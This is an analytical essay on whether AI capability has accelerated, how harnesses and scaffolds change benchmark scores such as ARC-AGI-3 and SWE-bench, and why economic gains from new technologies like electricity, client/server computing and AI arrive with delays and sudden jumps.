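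Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of capability and checked how well each predicted later results. Progress had clearly accelerated in the index, METR's time horizons and a combined mathematics score. In all three, separate straight lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted best. Reasoning models started with a jump and then improved two to three times as fast as non-reasoning models.

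The mathematics results are good evidence that reasoning training mattered more than scaffolds. Most of the mathematics score comes from problems with a single answer, where tools and agent loops help little. Better scaffolds should also have helped non-reasoning models, but those models improved slowly.

Progress did not accelerate on the fourth measure, WeirdML V2, which allows a model five attempts to submit working code and no external tools. We would expect this if tools caused the acceleration on the other measures. But Epoch notes that developers have not focused their reinforcement learning on this kind of test, so a lack of relevant training could explain the result equally well. Epoch also had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models.

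The dates also don't match, because the index speeds up about five months before the first reasoning models appeared. The one-off jump may explain this. Suppose the index was rising by 8 points a year, jumped by 2.5 points in September 2024 and then rose by 14 points a year. If an analyst fits two straight lines that have to meet, they meet at the point where the faster line, extended back in time, loses its 2.5-point lead. That takes 2.5/(14 − 8) = 0.42 years, or five months, which puts the break in April. This does not prove that reasoning training caused the whole acceleration. Developers also began to use more reinforcement learning and more computation per answer around the same time, and Epoch can't separate these effects.

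As progress on the index sped up, its steps became smaller and more frequent. The Decoder reports that GPT-4 led the index for about a year, but the leader has changed 17 times since February 2024, with each model leading for a median of about seven weeks. Epoch scored o1-mini at 136.6 and o1, released three months later, at 142.7. At the trend rate of 14 points a year, the index would have risen 3.7 points in that time, so the actual rise of 6.1 points put it about two months ahead of trend.

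Scaffolds may affect the index more in future because Epoch keeps changing the mix of benchmarks. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that Epoch began tracking 22 more benchmarks in about two months, including tests of agentic work, and that seven of the latest additions feed into the index.

A newer measurement suggests that progress at Anthropic has accelerated again. METR spent 11 weeks investigating the company's internal research and published its findings in November 2026. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic's own version of the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and it attributes most of the current acceleration to AI use in research.

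The shape of this trend depends on which models it includes. The blogger thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the released models alone could be read as showing a single jump at Claude Mythos and an otherwise unchanged rate. That reading no longer fits when Anthropic's unreleased models are included. Anthropic removed much of METR's evidence from the public version, so outsiders can't check how much of the acceleration came from models and how much from the software around them.

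### One model in two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 shows how much a harness can still matter for a strong model. The benchmark consists of turn-based puzzle games with no instructions. An agent has to work out each game's rules and goal by exploring, and complete its levels in as few actions as possible. Its score is based on how many actions it takes compared with human players. When the ARC Prize foundation released the benchmark in March 2026, the best AI score was about 0.5%.

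In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness. ARC Prize tested Astra at six reasoning-effort settings.

| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Provider Adapter score | Gap, points | Standard cost, $ thousands | Provider Adapter cost, $ thousands |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
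| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 | 26 | 17 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 | 37 | 18 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 | 41 | 19 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 | 48 | 19 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 | 38 | 21 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 | 50 | 23 |

The Standard harness carries forward only the notes Astra writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves Astra's private reasoning between requests and compacts long histories, but it contains no help with the puzzles themselves.

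OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, could lose what it had worked out during a game. ARC Prize's official harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. An agent that had spent twenty moves learning that one button lengthens a bar and another rotates it would have to work out the rule again if its notes were incomplete. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and turned on compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it generated a sixth as many tokens.

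OpenAI trains its models with their earlier reasoning available and runs them that way in ChatGPT and Codex. Much of the gain may therefore come from removing a handicap, as it did when GLM 5.1 no longer had to write its patches by hand. OpenAI has an interest in the higher score, but ARC Prize's tests of Astra support OpenAI's explanation. ARC Prize now publishes both scores, using the Standard harness to compare models under the same conditions and the Provider Adapter to measure how well a model performs with the features its developer designed for it.

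Comparing scores across the two harnesses exaggerates the jump between models. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* says that news coverage, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, a gap of 92 points. Sol's 7.8% came from the Standard harness, where the gap is 55 points. When both models have retained reasoning and compaction, the gap is about 62 points, though that comparison uses Sol's score on the public games and Astra's on a restricted set. Astra was a large step in either case, but the mixed comparison overstates the gap by at least 30 points.

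In the Standard harness, the best score rose by 62 points in less than six months, or more than 10 points a month. At that pace, the 37 points from the Provider Adapter equal less than four months of progress. This conversion is rough because the benchmark is new and its scores can't exceed 100%.

Earlier models may also have scored much higher in another harness. Strands Agents, which develops an open-source harness, reports 99.95% for Claude Opus 5, whose listed score is 30.16%. If that result holds on games the developers had not seen, almost all the capability was already available from an older model. But Strands Agents is reporting on its own product, and engineers can tune a harness to the public games.

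A test with very little elicitation indicates that Astra itself improved sharply too. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* measures performance when the model can't write out its reasoning. The horizon is probably between 15 and 40 minutes, though the estimate is rough because Astra solved nearly all the tasks in the suite. An earlier forecast, based on data up to April 2026, was for horizons of this kind to reach 30 minutes only at the end of the decade.

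### Forecasts for weak and strong scaffolds

Forecasters could include the benefit of a scaffold in their estimates if it changed predictably as models improved. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) tried to predict such benefits in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*. They reduced standard test scores for about a hundred public models to a few underlying measures of capability, then fitted an S-shaped curve relating these measures to performance on a more complex task. With data from weaker models, the method predicted how well GPT-4 would do as an agent. It also predicted how much models would gain from chain-of-thought prompting and from taking a majority vote over several answers.

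Such a curve describes an existing technique, so it can't predict the next one. Starace cites a study by Ndzomga of 33 scaffolds on eight benchmarks, in which changing the scaffold made predicted scores less accurate, but the ranking of agents stayed stable.

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, instead made separate forecasts for agents with low and high elicitation. They compared six forecasting methods on past data from 38 models and chose one with two steps:

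1. Use a model's release date to predict its Elo rating, which comes from people's choices between the answers of two chatbots.
2. Use the Elo rating to predict its score as an agent.

For the start of 2026, they forecast scores on SWE-bench Verified of 54% for agents with low elicitation and 87% for the best agents. By then, Anthropic had reported about 81% for Claude Opus 4.5 using its own scaffold, and the same model scored about 74% with mini-SWE-agent on the public leaderboard.

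| | Weak or simple scaffold | Strong scaffold | Gap, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 33% | 62% | 29 |
| Forecast for the start of 2026 | 54% | 87% | 33 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | about 74% | about 81% | about 7 |

The forecast for the best agents was 6 points too high, and the low-elicitation forecast was about 20 points too low. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their method might be too conservative because it ignored recent gains from longer reasoning. Newer models may also be able to do some of what once required a strong scaffold. Mini-SWE-agent may be a better scaffold than the one behind the 33%, and the two runs of Opus 4.5 may have differed in other settings.

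Faults in the benchmark make the smaller gap hard to interpret. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, chosen because models often failed them. At least 59.4% of these, or about 82 tasks, had tests that rejected correct repairs. An agent that repaired every bug but failed all 82 would score about 84%, so 81% may have been close to the practical limit. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training, which could raise their scores with any scaffold.

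If no agent could pass those 82 tasks, Opus 4.5 would have failed about 11% of the remaining 418 in mini-SWE-agent and 3% in Anthropic's scaffold, so the stronger scaffold would have removed more than two-thirds of the failures. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the failure rate would have fallen from 61% to 26%, a reduction of a little over half. These figures are only illustrative, because some agents pass faulty tests by luck or from memory. But they show that the gap could shrink from 29 points to 7 even if a good scaffold still prevented as large a share of avoidable failures as before.

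## Why new tools take years to pay off

Benchmark scores don't show how much work companies give to agents, or whether those companies produce more as a result. Some earlier technologies took decades to raise companies' output. The best-studied cases are general-purpose technologies such as steam power, electricity and computers. Many industries can use them, they keep improving, and they lead to inventions that build on them.

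### From a working tool to higher output

The delay usually has four steps, which the login agent can illustrate:

1. The technology arrives. The agent can repair most of the bugs in a benchmark.
2. Its complements are missing. At one company, the tests cover only half the code, nobody has written down how the older parts work, and nobody has decided who is responsible if the agent breaks something.
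3. The company builds the complements. Its engineers write tests, document the code and set permissions. This takes working hours but adds nothing that the company can sell, so output stays flat or falls.
4. Output rises once enough of the complements are in place.

*Technical Progress and Co-invention in Computing and in the Uses of Computers* (Bresnahan and Greenstein, 1996) calls the users' share of this work "co-invention" to distinguish it from the original invention. Digitopoly's *Private Returns on Technology Adoption* (2025) applies the same idea to smartphones and the web, and suggests that firms review what happened with those technologies before they turn to AI.

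Vendors build part of the scaffolding, and customers have to develop the rest themselves, which economists call co-invention. OpenAI can sell the same agent loop to every customer, but each customer has to work out which records the agent may read and which of its changes need a person's approval.

### The part of the job that stays slow

Suppose a software change takes ten hours of staff time: six to write and test the code, and four to agree on what the change should do, review it and release it. If an agent makes the writing and testing ten times faster, that part takes 0.6 hours. The whole job then takes 4.6 hours instead of ten, which is about 2.2 times faster.

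If AI speeds up a share f of a job by a factor of s and the rest is unchanged, the whole job goes 1/((1 − f) + f/s) times as fast. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law.

| Speed-up of the part that AI does | AI does 60% of the job | AI does 90% | AI does 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.4 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 10 times | 2.2 | 5.3 | 9.2 |
| 100 times | 2.5 | 9.2 | 50.3 |
| No limit | 2.5 | 10 | 100 |

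If AI does 60% of a job ten times faster, the whole job gets done 2.2 times faster. Making the AI another ten times faster raises that only to 2.5, while extending the original agent to 90% of the job raises it to 5.3. Much tooling work extends what an agent can do in this way, for example by connecting it to the system that releases software. A company that already has a capable coding agent may therefore gain more from better tooling than from a better model.

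The formula assumes that the rest of the job takes as long as before, but it could take longer. Reviewers may need more time for code that nobody on the team wrote. If the four hours become five, the overall gain falls from 2.2 to 1.8. Reviewers can also become a bottleneck. If they can check 20 changes a week, a team that starts producing 50 a week still releases only 20 unless it hires reviewers, automates some of the checks or lowers its standards.

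### Electric motors in factories

The best-known historical example is factory electrification. David (1990), in *The Dynamo and the Computer*, used it to explain why computers had spread without a matching rise in productivity. Light bulbs were available by 1879, and New York and London had generating stations by 1881 (History News Network). But in 1900, only 3% of homes used electric lighting, and electric motors supplied less than 5% of the power for factory machinery (*The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*, Faster, Please!).

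Steam engines still provided about 80% of factory power around 1900. Devine (1983) reports that electricity had overtaken steam by 1920 and provided about 78% in 1929, 45 years after a factory first used an electric motor.

The main obstacle was factory design. A steam-powered factory had one huge engine, which drove every machine through belts that all ran at the same speed. Owners stacked the machines on several floors around the engine, and its position determined how work moved through the building. An owner who replaced the engine with an electric motor and changed nothing else gained little.

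Drawing on David's account, Kapoor and Narayanan write in *AI as Normal Technology* that owners had to redesign their factories around production lines to benefit from electricity. They also had to change how they organised and controlled the work, which they could learn only by experiment. Workers had more autonomy in the new factories, so owners needed different ways to hire and train them. These changes took nearly 40 years from the opening of Thomas Edison's first central generating station.

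The gains then came fairly quickly. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) describes a marked acceleration in American manufacturing productivity after the First World War and attributes it to the new electric factory system, which saved on buildings and equipment and raised output per worker in many kinds of manufacturing.

Electricity's share of factory power rose by about 2.5 percentage points a year between 1900 and 1929. Because factories switched at different times, the national share would have risen gradually even if each factory had switched over a weekend. This fairly smooth adoption didn't make productivity growth steady, since much of the benefit came only after factories adopted the new design.

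*Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution* defends the comparison between electrification and computers against sceptics who see little in common between the two. But one difference matters for AI. A factory building lasts for decades, and its owner may reasonably wait until it wears out before replacing it, whereas a company can install new software in a day. A technology that consists largely of software would therefore be a better test of the comparison.

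### Companies that left the mainframe

Until the late 1980s, large organisations ran their payrolls, bookings and bank accounts on mainframes, which are large central computers. Client/server computing offered a replacement that divided the work between desktop computers (clients) and shared machines that held the data (servers). Prototypes worked, technologists expected a quick transition, and mainframe makers' sales and profits soon fell steeply. But widespread adoption took much longer.

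Bresnahan and Greenstein studied 12,545 sites in the United States that had a mainframe in 1989, close to 60% of all mainframe users. They followed these sites until 1994 and recorded when each one bought servers and when it gave up its last mainframe. They compared several explanations for the delay, each of which predicts that different sites would switch last.

| Explanation | Sites that should switch last |
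|---|---|
| The new system combines the best of both worlds, so sites with the most frustrating old systems gain most | Those with simple systems |
| Mainframe suppliers lock in their customers | Those that rely on the supplier's own software |
| Computing departments protect their jobs and skills | Those with powerful computing departments |
| Users have to reinvent their own systems and ways of working | Those with complex or unusual systems |

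The evidence favoured the last explanation, that complex and unusual systems were costly to reinvent and the software tools on the market could not easily lower that cost. Bresnahan and Greenstein rejected supplier lock-in and obstruction by computing departments as explanations, as well as the optimistic view that the sites with the worst problems would move first.

Scientific calculation moved to smaller machines in the 1970s and 1980s because it mainly needed speed and few people outside the laboratory depended on it. An airline's booking system was much harder to move because customers relied on it from minute to minute and hundreds of employees had built their work around it. Programmers who understood the new systems were scarce and expensive, and basic programming tools were hard to find at first. Early in the transition, companies kept adding mainframe capacity, though more slowly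 than before, while buying servers at an accelerating rate.

Hardware had typically made up a fifth to a quarter of a central computing department's budget, so even free machines would have left at least three quarters of the cost. Greenstein, in *Did Computer Technology Diffuse Quickly?*, similarly found that slow purchases of new hardware did not explain why users' economic gains lagged so far behind advances in computing. Between 1968 and 1983, the average mainframe in use was never more than six or seven years behind the best available.

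The study has two weaknesses. Its measure of a computing department's power was the share of important software that the site had written itself. A high share could mean that the department was able to block change, but it could also mean that the site had unusual needs, so the measure does not cleanly separate these two explanations. The sample also excludes new organisations that started with client/server systems and never owned a mainframe. With nothing to convert, they may have moved much faster.

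### When investment looks like a loss

Official statistics can make the delay look worse than it is. Economists estimate productivity growth indirectly, by splitting the growth of output into three parts:

growth of output = (capital's share of income × growth of capital) + (labour's share × growth of labour) + growth of productivity

Economists estimate productivity growth as the output growth left over after they account for measured inputs such as labor and capital. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2018) shows how this estimate goes wrong when a company invests in things its accounts don't record as assets, such as staff training and new ways of working.

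Suppose a firm has 100 workers, who each produce one unit a year. For two years, ten of them stop producing and redesign the firm's work around AI. The firm gives up 20 units of output to build an asset that doesn't appear in its accounts. In the third year, the ten return to production and the 100 workers make 115 units. Four of those units go to keeping the new methods up to date and providing a normal return on the investment, so the last column subtracts them.

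| Year | Recorded output | Unrecorded investment | Recorded output per worker | With the hidden asset counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 90 | 10 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 90 | 10 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 115 | 0 | 1.15 | 1.11 |

Recorded productivity falls by 10% and later rises by 28%, which gives the curve its J shape. If the hidden asset is counted, productivity rises by 11% and never falls. Leaving it out therefore makes progress look slower at first and more abrupt later than it is. The firm still must wait for its gains, because it has fewer goods to sell during the redesign.

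To estimate the size of these hidden assets, Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare companies' stock-market values with the value of their recorded assets. By this method, American productivity was 11.3% higher than the official figure at the end of 2004 and 15.9% higher at the end of 2017. The widening gap implies that official statistics understated productivity growth by about 0.3 percentage points a year. In the 2021 version of the paper, the 15.9% refers to assets connected with computer hardware and software. So after decades of investment, computing was still on the early part of the curve, where official figures understate growth.

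The method depends on investors valuing companies correctly. If they are too optimistic about a technology, their optimism looks like a hidden asset. This is a particular problem for AI, where share prices reflect high expectations. In 2018, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that AI's effect on measured productivity was small but growing.

### Whether the delays are getting shorter

*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn, 2010) estimated adoption lags for 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. It found that countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention on average, with shorter lags for newer technologies.

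This supports the view that AI will spread faster than electricity did, but the adoption lag only measures how long a technology takes to arrive in a country. The gains from electric motors came long after the first motor reached the United States. Chatbots reached most countries almost at once, so AI's adoption lag is close to zero, and nearly all the remaining delay is between first use and productive use.

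### AI at work so far

Early figures show that many people tried AI but used it for little of their work. Kapoor and Narayanan cite a survey from August 2024 in which 40% of American adults used generative AI. It accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours and raised labour productivity by an estimated 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. The estimate assumes a 25% gain during the hours when people use AI (0.125/0.5 and 0.875/3.5), so the total was small mainly because those hours were few.

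By one measure, generative AI spread faster than the personal computer. According to one survey, 40% of adults had adopted it within two years of the first mass-market product, compared with 20% within three years for PCs. Kapoor and Narayanan object that this comparison ignores how many hours people used each technology and how much more a PC cost than access to a chatbot. They think AI may even have spread more slowly, depending on the measure.

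Figures for a whole profession can mislead in a similar way. In a September 2025 guide on their website, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which most doctors used AI, but that figure includes uses such as transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before.

In software development, even heavy use of AI could raise output only a little. Suppose coding makes up 36% of the work behind a release and AI makes it 2.8 times as fast. If nothing else changes, the weakest-link formula gives a rise of only about 30% in releases. Review, testing and decisions about what to build would then take up most of the remaining time.

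In early 2025, METR tested how AI affected individual developers' speed. Sixteen experienced programmers worked on 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. They took 19% longer with AI, but afterwards believed it had made them about 20% faster. In a follow-up with newer tools, reported in February 2026, developers who returned from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. Some developers held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, so the follow-up may have missed some of the largest gains.

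None of these figures measures capability. A model can score highly on a bug-fixing benchmark and still slow down a programmer who already knows the code and has to check every suggestion. Low use doesn't show that a model is weak, either. In the same guide, Narayanan and Kapoor noted that fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users chose its "thinking" models on a given day, almost a year after OpenAI released the first one.

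Use of AI can also grow without replacing people. The Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, uses more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology. Prospect reports that the clinic also employs 55% more radiologists than it did when the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton predicted that AI would outperform them and said people should stop training new ones.

### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor give the fullest argument that AI's effects will take decades. They divide the process into four stages: invention of new methods, innovation (turning these into products), adoption by individuals and firms, and diffusion, which includes changes to organisations, laws and social norms. Each stage has its own speed limits, so a sudden improvement in models doesn't produce an equally sudden change in the economy.

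Their argument does not depend on capability slowing down. They say a model's performance, whether disappointing or impressive, should not count for or against their view. They think even AI that improves its own design would face external limits, such as regulation and the need to test it on real people and organisations.

Safety concerns cause some of the longest delays. Narayanan and Kapoor reviewed about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour or outcomes, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, and found that most still relied on decades-old statistical methods. More complex methods can fail in ways that tests don't reveal. Epic, a medical software company, sold a tool for predicting sepsis that did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so the tool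 was in effect using the doctor's diagnosis to predict the disease.

Products also need a great deal of work beyond the model. A social network's recommender system may use a general learning method, but engineers still have to write the surrounding rules and interface, which can run to about a million lines of code. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore argue that Sutton's "bitter lesson" does not imply that general models will make application development unnecessary. Much of what an organisation knows is unwritten, so developers may have to learn it separately in each industry or even each company.

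They also argue that AI often speeds up the wrong part of a job. Earlier software has already delivered many of the easy gains, and the remaining delays often come from regulation or coordination. Air traffic control in the United States still uses mid-twentieth-century technology, despite the obvious drawbacks of keeping it.

The delay applies mainly to uses that need an organisation's cooperation. As Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledged in May 2026, an attacker can cause harm with AI without going through slow organisational change. Misuse may therefore come quickly even if the economic effects are slow.

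### Why AI could spread faster

Narayanan and Kapoor agree that the wait for access to new technology has almost disappeared. People who wanted the internet in the 1990s had to wait for computers and connections to become affordable, but a company can now release a new AI feature to hundreds of millions of users at once. They think faster access has sped up diffusion only slightly, because people still need time to change how they work.

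Critics consider this too cautious. One argues in a reader's comment on AI as Normal Technology that AI companies' revenue has grown faster than that of almost any earlier business, which suggests real use and not just curiosity. Revenue is better evidence than the number of accounts, since customers who pay presumably expect some benefit. But it measures what customers spend, not what they gain, and in the early part of the J-curve they spend before they see the gains.

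Another objection is that gradual early effects wouldn't make AI continuous with past technologies. oliviahelens argues this in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, while accepting that AI's effects may be gradual at first. The logic is sound, since slow early adoption of both electricity and AI is consistent with similar later paths but doesn't prove that they will be similar.

The most important difference may be that AI can do part of the adapting. A coding agent can write missing tests and convert old programs, whereas an electric motor could not redesign a factory. Suppose a company needs five years to adapt its systems and an agent does 60% of that work ten times faster. By the weakest-link formula, the company would then need about 2.3 years. It would spend two of those years on the other 40%, which might include deciding who is responsible for mistakes, negotiating with staff and satisfying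 regulators.

According to Bresnahan and Greenstein, technologists similarly expected client/server computing to make co-invention easier, because office workers could write some of their own programs and programmers could quickly show users a version, get comments and revise it. But co-invention remained slow at complex sites. Coding agents do far more of the programming than those tools did, so this precedent is weak evidence about how much time they will save, but better evidence that programming was only part of the difficulty.

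The payoff from agents may come more from new companies than from old ones adapting faster. A firm founded around agents has no old workflow to redesign, and it can take customers from firms that must redesign theirs. New firms are likely to do this most easily in software and online services, where they can grow quickly, and least easily in hospitals or power grids, where licences, buildings and safety rules protect existing organisations.

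### When slow use slows capability

Slow adoption could also slow the models themselves, because developers depend on customers for revenue and for some of their training data.

Suppose a developer spends $10 billion on training this year and wants to triple that every year, while its revenue starts at $10 billion and doubles every year. In three years, it wants to spend $270 billion but has only $80 billion in revenue. Investors can cover the difference as long as they expect customers to pay later, so slow adoption doesn't immediately slow training. But if investors lose confidence, spending could fall abruptly even while adoption keeps rising smoothly.

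How much slow adoption holds back AI by limiting its data depends on the kind of work. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan argues that AI has largely finished learning from the internet and must now learn by doing, so slow adoption limits further innovation. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* compares AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, with Waymo's self-driving cars. AlphaZero became better at chess than any human after three hours of playing against itself. Waymo's cars have been in development for about 20 years because engineers have to evaluate each stage in careful road trials.

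Bug repair is closer to chess in how quickly it gives feedback, because a developer can train an agent on thousands of old bugs at once without waiting for customers. Feedback on other work is slower. If an agent negotiates with suppliers, its developer may have to wait months to find out whether a contract was good, and the companies involved may refuse to share the records.

Slow adoption should therefore do little to hold back AI capability in mathematics and much of programming, at least while investors keep paying for training. It could hold back capability considerably in medicine, management and physical work, where people have to use a model to learn what it gets wrong.

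## How late tooling can turn steady progress into sudden jumps

Developers release new models without waiting for companies to adapt to the previous ones, so the gap between what models could deliver and what people get from them can grow. Anything that closes this gap quickly looks like a jump. Gradual progress can also have an abrupt result without this gap, when a job requires a certain level of reliability and models slowly improve until they pass it.

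### Gains that wait for tooling

In "From GPT-4 to AGI", the first chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), Aschenbrenner attributes AI progress to more computing power, more efficient algorithms and "unhobbling", his term for removing handicaps that keep a model from using abilities it already has. The models of 2024 had no long-term memory, could barely operate a computer and mostly answered without working through a problem first. He expected that fixing these handicaps would lead to a "drop-in remote worker" by 2027, an agent that joins a company, reads its documents and messages as a new employee would, and works alone on a project for weeks.

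Aschenbrenner thought that much of the unused capability lay in thinking time. GPT-4 could use only a few hundred tokens of reasoning before it went off track, which he compared to a few minutes of human thought, while millions of tokens would be like months. In the board game Hex, a program that did about 16 times as much calculation while playing matched one with ten times as much training. If language models followed a similar rule, 10,000 times as much thinking would help about as much as 1,000 times as much training, or very roughly the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4. This estimate is weakly supported because it relies on one board game. But Aschenbrenner also guessed that a little reinforcement learning might unlock the unused capability by teaching models to plan and correct their mistakes, and a few months later OpenAI released models trained to reason. Epoch AI found an initial jump and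 faster growth in reasoning models, which suggests that some of the capability became usable at once and more became usable gradually.

Aschenbrenner separately argues that economic value could jump. Companies have to do a great deal of schlep (changing workflows and building infrastructure) to benefit from models that fall short of a remote worker. The remote worker itself would need much less, because it could use the same software and messages as the staff. Aschenbrenner considers it plausible that the schlep for intermediate models takes longer than unhobbling. If so, companies would still be underusing those models when the remote worker arrived, and its arrival would bring a sudden rise in economic value, which he calls a "sonic boom".

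Suppose the best model available could add 10 units of value in year 1, 20 in year 2 and so on, but companies need three years to integrate each model. In year 6, a developer releases a model that needs no integration.

| Year | Value the best model could add | Value added with a three-year delay throughout | Value added if the year-6 model needs no integration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 40 | 10 | 10 |
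| 5 | 50 | 20 | 20 |
| 6 | 60 | 30 | 60 |
| 7 | 70 | 40 | 70 |

Value rises by 40 units in year 6 instead of the usual 10. The extra 30 units are the three years of progress that the delay held back. If the available value doubled every year, a three-year delay would leave companies with an eighth of it, and ending the delay would multiply what they get by eight, on top of that year's doubling.

The jump depends on the delay ending suddenly. If each new model needed a little less integration than the last, and the delay shrank by half a year every year, value would rise steadily by 15 units a year for six years. Developers have so far removed the handicaps on Aschenbrenner's list in stages, with reasoning models in 2024 and coding agents in 2025, which looks more like the gradual case. An AI remote worker would still need accounts, permissions and a manager, as human ones do. Companies would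 also adopt it at different times, as factories did with electric motors, so a jump is more plausible in a single company or profession than in national output.

### Using up the overhang early

In 2023, Christiano defended publishing more about what agents can do, arguing that work on language model agents could make later progress less sudden. Companies were spending billions of dollars on larger models. If they spent only millions on agents, and agents turned out to matter a lot, small additional investments could greatly improve AI performance. He compared this neglected work to "dry tinder". Once agents became profitable, investment would rise rapidly and engineers would quickly make all the easy improvements.

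Suppose there are six easy improvements to scaffolds, each worth a month of progress. If engineers find two a year from 2023 to 2025, each one is a small step. If nobody looks until 2026, when the work becomes worthwhile, engineers might find all six in a few weeks, and AI systems would gain half a year of progress at once. AI systems end up equally capable in both cases, but people have less time to react in the second.

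Christiano guessed that using better agents to bring AI progress forward by one day would slow later progress by about half a day, because the easy improvements would already have been made. He was sympathetic to estimates from 0 to 0.9 days. Agents would therefore still speed up AI overall, but he considered time more valuable later, when researchers can study dangerous behaviour directly and governments pay more attention. He guessed that for technical safety research, a later day is worth about twice as much as a day now.

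| Days given back for each day brought forward | Value gained later, at two for one | Value lost now | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 1.8 | 1 | +0.8 |

Under his central guesses, the effect on safety is neutral. He thought the exchange rate for policy work was higher still, which would make the overall effect positive. He also believed that agents built from steps people can understand are safer than larger models trained end to end, though developers have since done a lot of end-to-end training. Even so, he was hesitant about deliberately speeding up agents to improve safety.

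Critics object that this brings dangerous capability forward. The earlier day is certain, while the half day returned depends on a guess about future investment. As Christiano acknowledged, successful agents also attract money to AI as a whole, which could speed up the training of larger models. Some people argue that progress today speeds up progress tomorrow. Christiano thought the previous ten years of AI suggested the opposite, but he did not give his evidence.

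His argument also assumes that lack of effort is what holds agents back. If the models themselves are too weak, there isn't much overhang for early scaffolds to use up, and later models may make those scaffolds obsolete.

### Whether there was still an overhang in 2025

Researchers returned to the question in a 2025 online debate, where one side argued that evaluators consistently underestimate what existing models can do. Its main advocate cited products like Cursor and Claude Code, and said that even an hour spent learning to write better prompts brought large gains. He also thought organisations that test AI for danger face a dilemma, because weak scaffolds miss capabilities and give false reassurance, while publishing strong ones helps competitors build better agents.

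Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher at Redwood Research, thought the overhang had probably shrunk or held steady since GPT-4. Developers now train models by reinforcement learning on many kinds of task, and this should bring out most of what a model can do on similar tasks with a similar amount of computation. He thought a sizeable overhang could remain in several places:

- Messy real-world work, where software can't easily check the result. He proposed estimating this gap by assuming that better elicitation could make a model as good at messy tasks as it is at the tasks it practised.
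- Very large amounts of computation per task, at costs similar to human wages or well above them. He could imagine this being worth 6 to 12 months of progress.
- Unusual abilities in which a model already exceeds people but which nobody has put to use.

If time horizons double every four months, a six-to-twelve-month overhang equals a factor of about 3 to 8 in time horizon. But Greenblatt thought such systems would cost too much to be practical, so falling prices would release the overhang gradually.

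Another participant thought that poor elicitation held agents back most in less commercial settings. In Anthropic's Project Vend, for example, a Claude model ran a small shop and made many mistakes, which Anthropic attributed largely to missing prompts and business tools. The participant guessed that engineers had spent at least ten times as many hours on Claude Code as on scaffolds for such experiments. Others replied that running a shop or operating a browser may simply be harder for models than coding.

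Evidence from bug repair favours Greenblatt, since mature harnesses differ little there. But the 2026 ARC-AGI-3 results show that a large gap can still exist on an unfamiliar kind of task, even with a heavily trained model. An overhang is also hard to rule out in advance, because evaluators can test only the elicitation methods they have thought of.

### Fifty steps in a row

Progress can feel sudden even when tooling isn't late. Suppose the login agent needs 50 independent steps to repair a bug, and one uncorrected mistake ruins the repair. If it gets each step right with probability q and corrects no mistakes, its chance of success is q⁵⁰. The table also includes agents that notice and fix a share r of their mistakes, which raises the probability to (1 − (1 − q)(1 − r))⁵⁰.

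| Reliability per step | No mistakes repaired | Half repaired | 80% repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 8% | 28% | 61% |
| 98% | 36% | 61% | 82% |
| 99% | 61% | 78% | 90% |
| 99.9% | 95% | 98% | 99% |

Without repairs, raising the agent's success rate on each step from 95% to 99% cuts its mistakes to a fifth and raises its success rate on the whole task from 8% to 61%.

Error recovery makes this rise less steep. For an agent that repairs 80% of its mistakes, the same improvement adds 29 percentage points instead of 53. But learning to recover can also cause a jump. If an agent with 95% reliability per step starts to repair 80% of its mistakes, its success rate rises from 8% to 61%, as it would if the agent made a fifth as many mistakes. A model can learn this skill in training, or engineers can provide part of it by connecting a test runner that reveals mistakes. Some mistakes cannot be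 repaired, such as deleting the only copy of a file or misunderstanding the request in a way that no test detects.

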